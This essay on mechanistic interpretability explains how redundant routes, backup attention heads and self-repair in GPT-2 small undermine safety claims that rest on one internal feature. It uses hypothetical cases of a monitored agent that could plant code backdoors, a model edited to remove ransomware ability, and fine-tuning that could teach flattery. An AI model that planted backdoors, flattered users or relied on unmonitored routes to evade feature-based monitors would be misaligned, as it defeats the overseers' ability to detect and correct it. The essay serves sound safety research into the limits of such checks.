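# Redundancy, self-repair and alternative pathways as limits on single-feature safety claims

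## Safety claims that rest on one internal feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Some researchers hope to use its findings in safety arguments. They identify an internal feature that accompanies a dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving a user, and argue that the behaviour is absent because the feature is inactive, or because they removed it or suppressed it during training. This argument can fail if the network can produce the behaviour in more than one way. Experiments have repeatedly found this property, known as redundancy, in language models.

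Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. A safety argument usually has to show that a capability is absent, which makes evidence from inside the network attractive. They count verifying absence among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed.

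### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

The attention heads move information between positions in the text. For every position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. Each position has a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector. The match between one position's query and another's key sets the weight, and the value carries the information. The MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to expand it, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies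 the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. Barez and colleagues associate MLP layers with transforming features and retrieving facts.

Neither part of a layer replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At any layer, the vector at a given position equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLP layers, apart from some rescaling. This running sum is called the residual stream. An early component's output remains available to all later layers unless one of them adds a vector that cancels it.

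After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, which depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" has a logit of 15 and "Lyon" a logit of 11, the odds in favour of "Paris" over "Lyon" are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. Researchers who alter something inside a model often measure the effect as a change in the difference between two logits.

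### Features, directions and SAE latents

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, for instance that a text is in French or that a piece of code has a security flaw. Researchers usually identify a feature with a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the vectors it computes as it processes an input. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so the direction may point anywhere in the space. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is an activation, the projection h · r (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature is silent when its projection stays near its resting value, which for simplicity can be taken as zero.

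Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings. Simple classifiers and interventions based on single directions work for many concepts, but other concepts are spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that controls a behaviour, as one does for refusal of harmful requests, may not be the only representation of the concept.

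A common way to find a direction is to take the average activation over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. This requires knowing beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. For an activation x, each unit i of the autoencoder has the activity

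fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the directions dᵢ that belong to its units, plus a constant vector c:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activity, and the penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Templeton and colleagues call the units "features". "SAE latents" is a more cautious name, since a unit of the autoencoder may not correspond to anything the model itself uses.

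The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Before giving a latent a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues ran two checks. They tested whether the concept was reliably present in the text when the latent was active, using another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade the match from 0 to 3. They also changed the latent's activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. Some of the latents they found were for deception, power-seeking and flaws in code. They cautioned against reading much into these latents' existence, because a model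 can represent the idea of lying without being disposed to lie.

### Steering and ablation

To find out what a direction does, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

h′ = h + a r

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the activation the other way. Directional ablation instead subtracts from the activation its projection onto the direction:

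h′ = h − (h · r) r

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whereas the amount that directional ablation removes depends on the activation, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let h = (4, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto r is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Steering with a = 2 gives (5.2, 3.6), whose projection is 6. Directional ablation gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is 0. Steering with a = −4 would give the same result for this activation. But for h = (1, 3), whose projection is 3, steering with a = −4 changes the projection to −1, while directional ablation still changes it to 0.

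Ablating r preserves an activation's projection onto any direction perpendicular to r, but changes its projection onto directions that overlap with r. In the example, ablation unintentionally reduces the projection of (4, 2) onto the vertical direction (0, 1) from 2 to −1.2. Overlaps in real models are typically much smaller, but they are hard to avoid entirely. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions can at best be nearly perpendicular. If researchers ablate r at only one layer, a later layer can write it back into the residual stream, so they often repeat the ablation at every layer.

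Researchers also ablate whole components, such as attention heads, by replacing a component's output with something uninformative and observing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is simple, but later layers may then receive a vector unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps the constant part of its contribution and discards what was specific to the input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. For example, if a head carries the name "Mary" forward from earlier in a sentence, researchers might replace its output with its output on a sentence about John, which is realistic but contains the wrong information.

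### Safety cases

Findings of this kind inform decisions about AI systems through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Fields including aviation, car-making and healthcare have used them since. The main claim, that the system is safe enough for this use, rests on narrower claims, each of which needs an argument connecting it to evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence into seven families, including mechanistic evidence and more familiar kinds such as empirical tests, formal methods and operational data.

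Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues also criticize how safety cases have been adapted for AI. In other industries, a safety case begins with design and continues until the system goes out of service, while much of the work on frontier AI uses safety cases to justify a finished model at the point of release.

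OpenAI has started to apply the idea of a safety case earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers a model's path from research through internal use to public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

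### Monitoring, removal and prevention

A single-feature claim is a safety claim whose evidence about the model's internals is about one feature or direction. Such claims take at least three forms, which the invented cases below illustrate.

People make monitoring claims when they see that a feature is inactive and conclude that the behaviour linked to it is not occurring. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent maintain its payment software. Researchers have found a direction in the agent's activation space that separates backdoored code from ordinary code. The projection of the agent's activations onto this direction is 8 or more when it writes code with a hidden backdoor, and below 2 when it writes ordinary code. A monitor computes the projection at every token and raises an alarm if it exceeds 5. After a month without an alarm, the bank's engineers conclude that the agent has planted no backdoors.

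A removal claim draws a conclusion about what the model can do. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that can write working ransomware. Its researchers find a direction r that is active while the model plans such code. They change each matrix W that writes to the residual stream into W − r(rᵀW) and remove the r component from any constant terms, so that no component can add anything along r. This is equivalent to directional ablation at every layer, built permanently into the weights. The model wrote working ransomware for 430 of 500 test requests before the edit and for none after it. The company announces that the model cannot write ransomware.

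Prevention claims are about what a model learned. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a customer-service model by training it further on conversations that customers rated highly. Customers like flattery, so the firm fears that the model will learn to flatter. The firm's researchers find a direction for flattery in the original model and add a penalty proportional to (h · r)² to the training objective to discourage use of that direction. At the end of training, the average projection onto that direction is no higher than at the start, so the firm concludes that the model has not learned to flatter.

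### The argument they share

The bank, the company and the firm all reason in the same way:

1. In tests, the feature drives the behaviour.
2. In the case at hand, the feature is absent.
3. No other route produces the behaviour.
4. Therefore the behaviour is absent.

Researchers have to show experimentally that the feature drives the behaviour. Typically, they find that the behaviour becomes more frequent when they steer along the direction, or rarer when they ablate it. A correlation would be weaker support, because the bank's monitor, for instance, might have picked up a direction that accompanies backdoors in the test examples without contributing to them.

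The three cases differ in how they establish that the feature is absent and in what they conclude from its absence. The bank uses a monitor to observe that the feature is absent, and concludes that an act did not happen. The company removes the feature by editing the weights, and concludes that the model lacks an ability. The firm trains the model to lack the feature, measures whether it is absent at the end, and concludes that the model lacks a habit.

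In the remaining premise, a route is a chain of internal computation that is enough to produce the behaviour. Arguments of this kind usually leave that premise unstated. The bank's report, for example, would give the test results and the month of low readings, then go straight to the conclusion.

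## Redundant causes and why testing parts one at a time misses them

Researchers who want to show that no other route produces a behaviour have to rule out causes they have not found. They usually alter one part of the network at a time and watch the output. If two parts can each produce the behaviour on their own, this method may find neither.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if removing the part makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Barez and colleagues pair each property with an experiment. Ablation, which removes the part, tests for necessity. To test for sufficiency, researchers run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the part's activation from an input that contains it, and check whether the behaviour appears.

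A part can be sufficient without being necessary, like either of two keys that open the same door. It can also be necessary without being sufficient, like the fuel in a petrol engine, which also needs a spark.

A single-feature claim infers that a behaviour is absent because a feature is absent, so the feature must be necessary for the behaviour. Steering cannot show that it is. If adding a direction makes a model write ransomware, the direction is enough to trigger the behaviour in that network, but something else may be enough too. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common mistake, in which experimenters alter some components, see the behaviour change, and call those components "the" mechanism. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged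 that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the methods support.

### What ablation shows about two parts

Suppose parts A and B of a network both help to produce an output y. They might be parallel routes, both active, with y = A OR B. B might instead be a backup that stays silent while A is active and takes over when A stops. Or their contributions might add up, so that y = A + B. The table gives y in each case, with 1 for an active part and 0 for a silent one. The last column gives y when researchers ablate A but freeze B at its value in the intact network.

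| Arrangement | Intact | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Ablate A, freeze B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel routes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If A and B are parallel routes to y, ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes y. Someone who tested A, restored it, and then tested B would conclude that neither matters. These ablations give the same results when B is a dormant backup for A, so they can't distinguish the two cases. Freezing B at its normal value while ablating A does distinguish them, because a parallel route still produces y, while a dormant backup stays inactive and y disappears.

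When components' contributions add together, ablating any one of them has an effect, but the effect may be small. Suppose ten attention heads each add 0.5 to the correct word's lead in logits over its nearest rival, for a total lead of 5. The odds in favor of the correct word are then about 148 to 1. Ablating one head lowers them to about 90 to 1, so the correct word still ranks first. Ablating all ten makes the odds even. If researchers count a head as important only when ablating it shifts the lead by at least 1, they will miss all ten.

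Many real cases probably lie between a sum and an "or". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that both excite a third, whose response levels off. Suppose the third neuron's activity is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = 6A + 6B − 3, where A and B are 1 if the corresponding neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Its activity is 0.9999 when both neurons are active, 0.953 when one is, and 0.047 when neither is. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the activity by about 0.05, but ablating both lowers it by 0.95, around ten times the sum of the separate effects.

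### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers trying to define causation ran into the same difficulty. Courts use the "but-for" test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. An ablation applies this test to a part of a network.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks strike together, either throw alone would have shattered the bottle, so neither passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it matches the case of parallel routes. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it had she not thrown. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test again, even though it broke the bottle. This is called preemption, and it matches the case of the dormant backup.

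Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the but-for test and its blind spots. Under overdetermination, ablating one component at a time finds neither cause. Under preemption, Mueller expects researchers to find the active component but to miss its backup until they have ablated the active one. However, they won't find the active component this way if the backup makes up for the whole loss, as it does in the table above, where ablating A has no effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), known backups in language models make up for only part of the loss, so ablation usually still detects the component they replace.

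It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can be detected. Mueller still objects to treating the missed causes as a small loss, because networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then miss those kinds in particular.

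Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repairs the but-for test by letting the investigator freeze some of the facts. X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables (possibly none), freezing them at the values they actually had and changing X would have prevented the outcome.
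3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

This handles preemption well. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who is refused a loan because she is a woman. Her credit is also bad, but the lender never checks it. If Alice were a man, the lender would have checked her credit and refused the loan anyway, so her gender fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that no credit check failed, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. The last column of the table above applies the same operation to a network.

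Overdetermination is more contentious. In Halpern's example, a forest burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Two earlier versions of the definition let the investigator suppose that the match never fell. The fire then depends on the lightning, and the same reasoning applies to the match, so each event counts as a cause. The 2015 version only lets the investigator hold variables at their actual values, so the match still falls and removing the lightning alone doesn't prevent the fire. Both events have to change, so they count together as one cause, and each is only part of it.

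*What caused what?* (2017) objects that Halpern's definition arguably gets the logic backwards, because it treats the lightning and the match as two separate causes when the fire needs both, but as a single joint cause when either would be enough. Halpern acknowledges that the older verdict has some appeal but prefers the new one for distinguishing the two situations. Halpern also shows that the verdict depends on the choice of variables. If the model records whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, each event becomes a full cause again. For someone planning an ablation, the dispute is mostly about the word "cause", but Halpern's joint cause is useful because it lists what an experimenter must remove together to stop the outcome.

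To assess a removal claim, developers also need to know whether a dormant backup would cause the model to write ransomware after they edit it. No account of actual causation is meant to answer that question. A backup that was dormant before the edit is not an actual cause of any ransomware the model wrote then.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can go beyond simple ablation by using two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". With the Colosseum prompt as the clean input and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one, the experimenter can put one part's corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether this breaks the answer "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda call this resample ablation, or noising. The experimenter can also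 copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restores "Rome", which they call denoising.

The two procedures can pick out different parts. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by sorting a component's incoming connections into three kinds of logic gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component responds only if all its inputs are active. In an OR gate, one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute independently and their effects sum.

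Chen and colleagues built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads. In the AND and OR gates, each head outputs 1, so the receiver gets an input x of 0, 1 or 2. The AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1) and the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the receiver passes on their sum.

| Gate | Neither head active | One head active | Both heads active |
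|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 |

Corrupting one head in a clean run moves the gate from the right-hand column to the middle one. This test detects both heads of the AND gate, whose output falls from 1 to 0, but neither head of the OR gate, whose output stays at 1. Restoring one head in a corrupted run moves the gate from the left-hand column to the middle one. Restoring either head raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND gate's output at 0. The ADDER gate's output changes in both experiments.

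Most methods for finding circuits corrupt clean runs, so they handle OR gates badly. Some programs test the connections in order and leave each one corrupted if the output barely changes. In an OR gate, such a program discards the first head it tests and keeps the other, because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit performs the task but lacks one of the model's working routes, and the search order determines which one. Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, with everything else intact, miss both heads.

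Restoring misses fully dormant backups, a case the three gates do not cover. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, since either component is enough. The comparison works for corrupting, but a fully dormant backup is inactive in the clean run, so copying its clean activation into a corrupted run restores nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a backup can look exactly like a component that does nothing when single components are measured in an intact model. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into inactive components, which could expose a backup, provided the experimenter knows what its activation looks like when it is working.

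### OR gates in a language model

Chen and colleagues then looked for the three gates in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model often used in such research. In the main task, the model had to finish sentences in which, for instance, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the missing last word is "Mary". The other two tasks were to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year and to choose a pronoun that agrees with its noun. The researchers ran each search in both directions and compared the resulting circuits. They classed a connection as AND if it appeared only when they corrupted clean runs, as OR if it appeared only when they restored corrupted ones, and as ADDER if it appeared in both.

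When Chen and colleagues removed one OR connection into a component, the model's output barely changed. This was partly to be expected, because they had chosen these connections for showing little effect under corruption. Their comparison with earlier work on the "Mary" task is more informative, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already described what many of the heads do in that task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. This is what one would expect if OR gates join interchangeable routes. Because Chen and colleagues found the OR connections by restoring, the heads behind them must carry usable information in the clean run, which makes them candidates for the overdetermination that Mueller had not yet seen.

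ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates. This agrees with Mueller's view that effects mostly add up, and suggests that pure OR gates are a minor part of how GPT-2 small does these tasks. The sorting also depends on the chosen sizes of the two circuits. If the search that restores activations returns many fewer connections than the search that corrupts them, some ADDER connections end up in the AND group. Chen and colleagues made the two circuits equally large and found that this kept such errors acceptably low.

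Combining both directions also improved the circuits. At equal sizes between 100 and 5,000 connections, removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing one found by corruption alone. The combined circuits performed the task no better by themselves, so testing whether a circuit works in isolation would not have revealed that the corruption-only circuits lacked some of the routes.

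### The cost of testing combinations

A direct remedy is to ablate parts in combination, but there can be too many combinations to test. A model with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all, which gives 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Researchers could test all of these because the model is so small. A sparse autoencoder with 60,000 latents gives about 1.8 billion pairs and 36 trillion triples. At a thousand tests a second, the pairs would take three weeks and the triples more than 1,100 years. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, gives about 580 trillion pairs.

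Ablating parts in triples can also miss redundancy, because if a behaviour has four parallel routes, every triple ablation leaves at least one of them working. Even larger sets can be needed when many parts add up to an all-or-nothing outcome. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. No single voter could have changed the result, but any eight of the 17 could have changed it by switching sides, and there are 24,310 such groups of eight.

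Single ablations can also make a part look more important than it is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three parts. One part carries x₂, and the other two each carry x₁. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing only one copy makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, so each copy looks necessary when ablated alone. Removing both makes the output correct again. This matters for claims that a behaviour has been removed, because a behaviour that vanishes after one ablation may come back after another.

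Hadad and colleagues also prove that removing a set of parts blocks a behaviour if the set includes at least one part from every working circuit. For example, if a behaviour has one route through parts 1 and 2, one through parts 2 and 3, and one through part 4 alone, removing parts 2 and 4 blocks all three. The proof assumes that adding parts never stops a circuit from working, which is not true of their example with the two cancelling copies. Finding the smallest blocking set is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Modern solvers can often find it in practice, but they need a list of the circuits or of the sets that block them. In experiments on small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues listed only blocking sets of up to three parts.

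### Completeness

Researchers usually have one candidate circuit and want to know whether it contains every route. Wang and colleagues introduced a formal criterion for this. Let M be the whole model and C a circuit within it. F(C) is the circuit's average performance on a task when everything outside it is ablated. In the "Mary" task, performance means the lead in logits of the correct name over the other one. C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if the score

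|F(C\K) − F(M\K)|

is small for every subset K of C. Here C\K is the circuit without the parts in K, and M\K is the model without them. A complete circuit therefore has to match the model both when it is intact and after any further damage to its parts.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and joins them with an OR. Suppose either circuit alone achieves a lead of 3, and with neither the lead is 0. A researcher who has found only C₁ will find it faithful, because F(C₁) and F(M) are both 3. If K, the part removed, is all of C₁, the candidate circuit is empty and has a lead of 0, while the model still has C₂ and a lead of 3, so the incompleteness score is 3. If the candidate circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, removing C₁ leaves C₂ in both the candidate circuit and the model, so the incompleteness score is 0.

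Testing every subset is difficult because a circuit of n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the "Mary" task has 26 attention heads, which gives about 67 million subsets, and for each one they would have to run both the circuit and the model on many sentences. They judged this intractable. A large computing budget might cover it today for a model as small as GPT-2, but each added part doubles the number of subsets, and a circuit of 100 parts has about 10³⁰.

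Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample of subsets. They drew some at random, made others from whole groups of heads with the same function, and built the rest one part at a time, always adding the part that most increased the score. Only the last method found large gaps between the circuit and the model. So a low score on random subsets is weak evidence of completeness, because the subsets that reveal gaps may be rare.

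Chen and colleagues avoid sampling by checking only the case where K is the whole circuit. They remove the circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. This detects a second route that lies entirely outside the circuit. It does not establish that the circuit contains everything the model uses, because removing half of an AND gate disables the gate, so a circuit that contains only that half can pass.

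The company with the ransomware model ran the same kind of test on a "circuit" made up of one direction. After the edit, no test request produced working ransomware, so no other route took over on those requests.

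## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues came across the first known example of self-repair in a language model while working out how GPT-2 small does the "Mary" task. Self-repair means that later parts of a network compensate, within a single run, for the ablation of an earlier part. When the researchers ablated the heads that supplied the answer, the model still gave it.

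### The task and its circuit

The task's full name is indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, which had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

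To find the heads that write the answer, they measured each head's direct effect, which is what a component contributes to the output when everything downstream stays fixed. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, and held all other heads at their original values. The logit difference dropped sharply for three heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.)

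These are the name mover heads. At the end of the prompt they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name into the residual stream as a prediction. They also copy other names. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

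The name movers depend on earlier heads. Some of these detect that "John" has already occurred, and four others, the S-inhibition heads, use this information to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". Two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit and so counteract the name movers. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

### Removing all the name movers at once

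Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together to check that they had not overlooked any others. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only about 5%.

Wang and colleagues then remeasured direct effects with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had contributed little in the intact model now contributed the most. Of the two negative heads, 10.7 now raised the answer, and the other lowered it less than before. The researchers gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and no other known role. They called this selection arbitrary and reported that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behavior.

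The eight heads behaved differently in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resembled name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, which does little to favour one name over the other. Head 11.2 favoured the first "John", and head 9.7 favoured the second. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust, but self-repair also occurs in models trained without dropout.

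With the backups included, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, but it failed the completeness test. A greedy search, which built up sets of heads one at a time, found some sets whose removal from both the circuit and the model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets made little sense as groups, so Wang and colleagues could not say what their circuit lacked. One set, for example, contained two name movers, two heads that detect the repeated name, and a head that records which word came before.

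The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative heads. It matched the intact model slightly better than the full circuit did, but it failed even the tests with random sets and whole classes of heads, which the full circuit had passed. The greedy search found gaps of similar size in both circuits, so adding the eight backups had closed only the gap the researchers already knew about.

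### Copy suppression

The negative heads change for a different reason than the backups do. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly corrects the tendency of earlier layers to predict words that have already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", for example, those layers may predict "love" again. Head 10.7 responds by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism, copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

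In the "Mary" task, the name movers predict a word that occurs earlier in the prompt, so the negative heads suppress it, though not enough to change the answer. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less. Suppose the name movers add 3 to Mary's lead and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1. Ablating the name movers removes both contributions, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3. Someone who knew only the name movers' direct effect would conclude that something had made up for a third of the loss.

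McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair comes from weaker copy suppression. They ablated name movers and calculated each later head's share of the total change in contributions to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. These heads compensate by suppressing Mary's name less, not by supplying it, so their share of the self-repair is not evidence of a second route to the answer.

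The backup heads do supply the name. McDougall and colleagues found that they attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers stop. It is less clear what they respond to. The name movers raise Mary's logit by writing in a particular direction, but when the researchers removed that direction from the signal reaching the later heads, most of the backups behaved almost as before. Something else in the name movers' output controls them, so a researcher who monitored only the "Mary" direction could not predict when the backups would supply the name.

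### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups because they happened to measure the model again after damaging it. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, conditional co-ablation. It starts from a set of primary heads that researchers already know, in this case the three name movers, and ranks all the other heads as possible backups:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
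2. Ablate each remaining head by itself and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the logits of this damaged model.
4. In the damaged model, ablate each remaining head again and measure the change from the logits recorded in step 3.
5. Subtract each head's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

The size of a change is

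E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ discards any shift common to all tokens, which would not affect the probabilities. Gong and colleagues average E over the prompts. The formula does not refer to the correct answer, so the prompts need no labels.

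A backup head scores high because its effect grows once the primary heads are removed. A head whose effect stays the same, including one that never matters, scores near zero. On average, the effect of the eight documented backups grew by 0.076, while that of the other heads hardly changed. The procedure needs two ablations per candidate, so the number of ablations grows in proportion to the number of heads, not the number of pairs. It took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

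Gong and colleagues judged the ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model (step 2) | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation in the damaged model (step 4) | 0.758 |
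| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result depends on starting from the right heads. When the researchers instead started with random sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.426. Even with the right starting set, the top eight heads included only four of the documented backups, and the top twenty included six.

The backups are also easier to find in the intact model than the table suggests. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers, which requires no ablation, and reached 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing how name movers work. Both rankings can work because the backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant.

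### How much the backups replace

Gong and colleagues also added up the direct contributions of different groups of heads to the logit difference, before and after ablating the name movers:

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The groups do not add up exactly to the total because other parts of the model also contribute. The total fell by 11%, more than the 5% that Wang and colleagues found, but this experiment used different prompts and replaced the heads' outputs with zeros. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other 133 heads' contribution rose by 1.17, so each group supplied about half of the compensation. The 133 heads include the two negative heads, so this is roughly consistent with the 39% that McDougall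 and colleagues attributed to copy suppression.

Ablating the name movers while freezing the eight backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than ablating the name movers alone. The backups' response to the ablation therefore causes part of the repair.

Ablating these heads one at a time captures only about half of their combined effect. Ablating each of the eleven name movers and backups separately lowers the logit difference by amounts that add up to 0.67, while ablating all eleven together lowers it by 1.30. Even then, about half of the original 2.57 remains, and the model gets 71% of the prompts right, where guessing between the two names would get 50%. The model must therefore also use components other than the name movers and their documented backups for this task.

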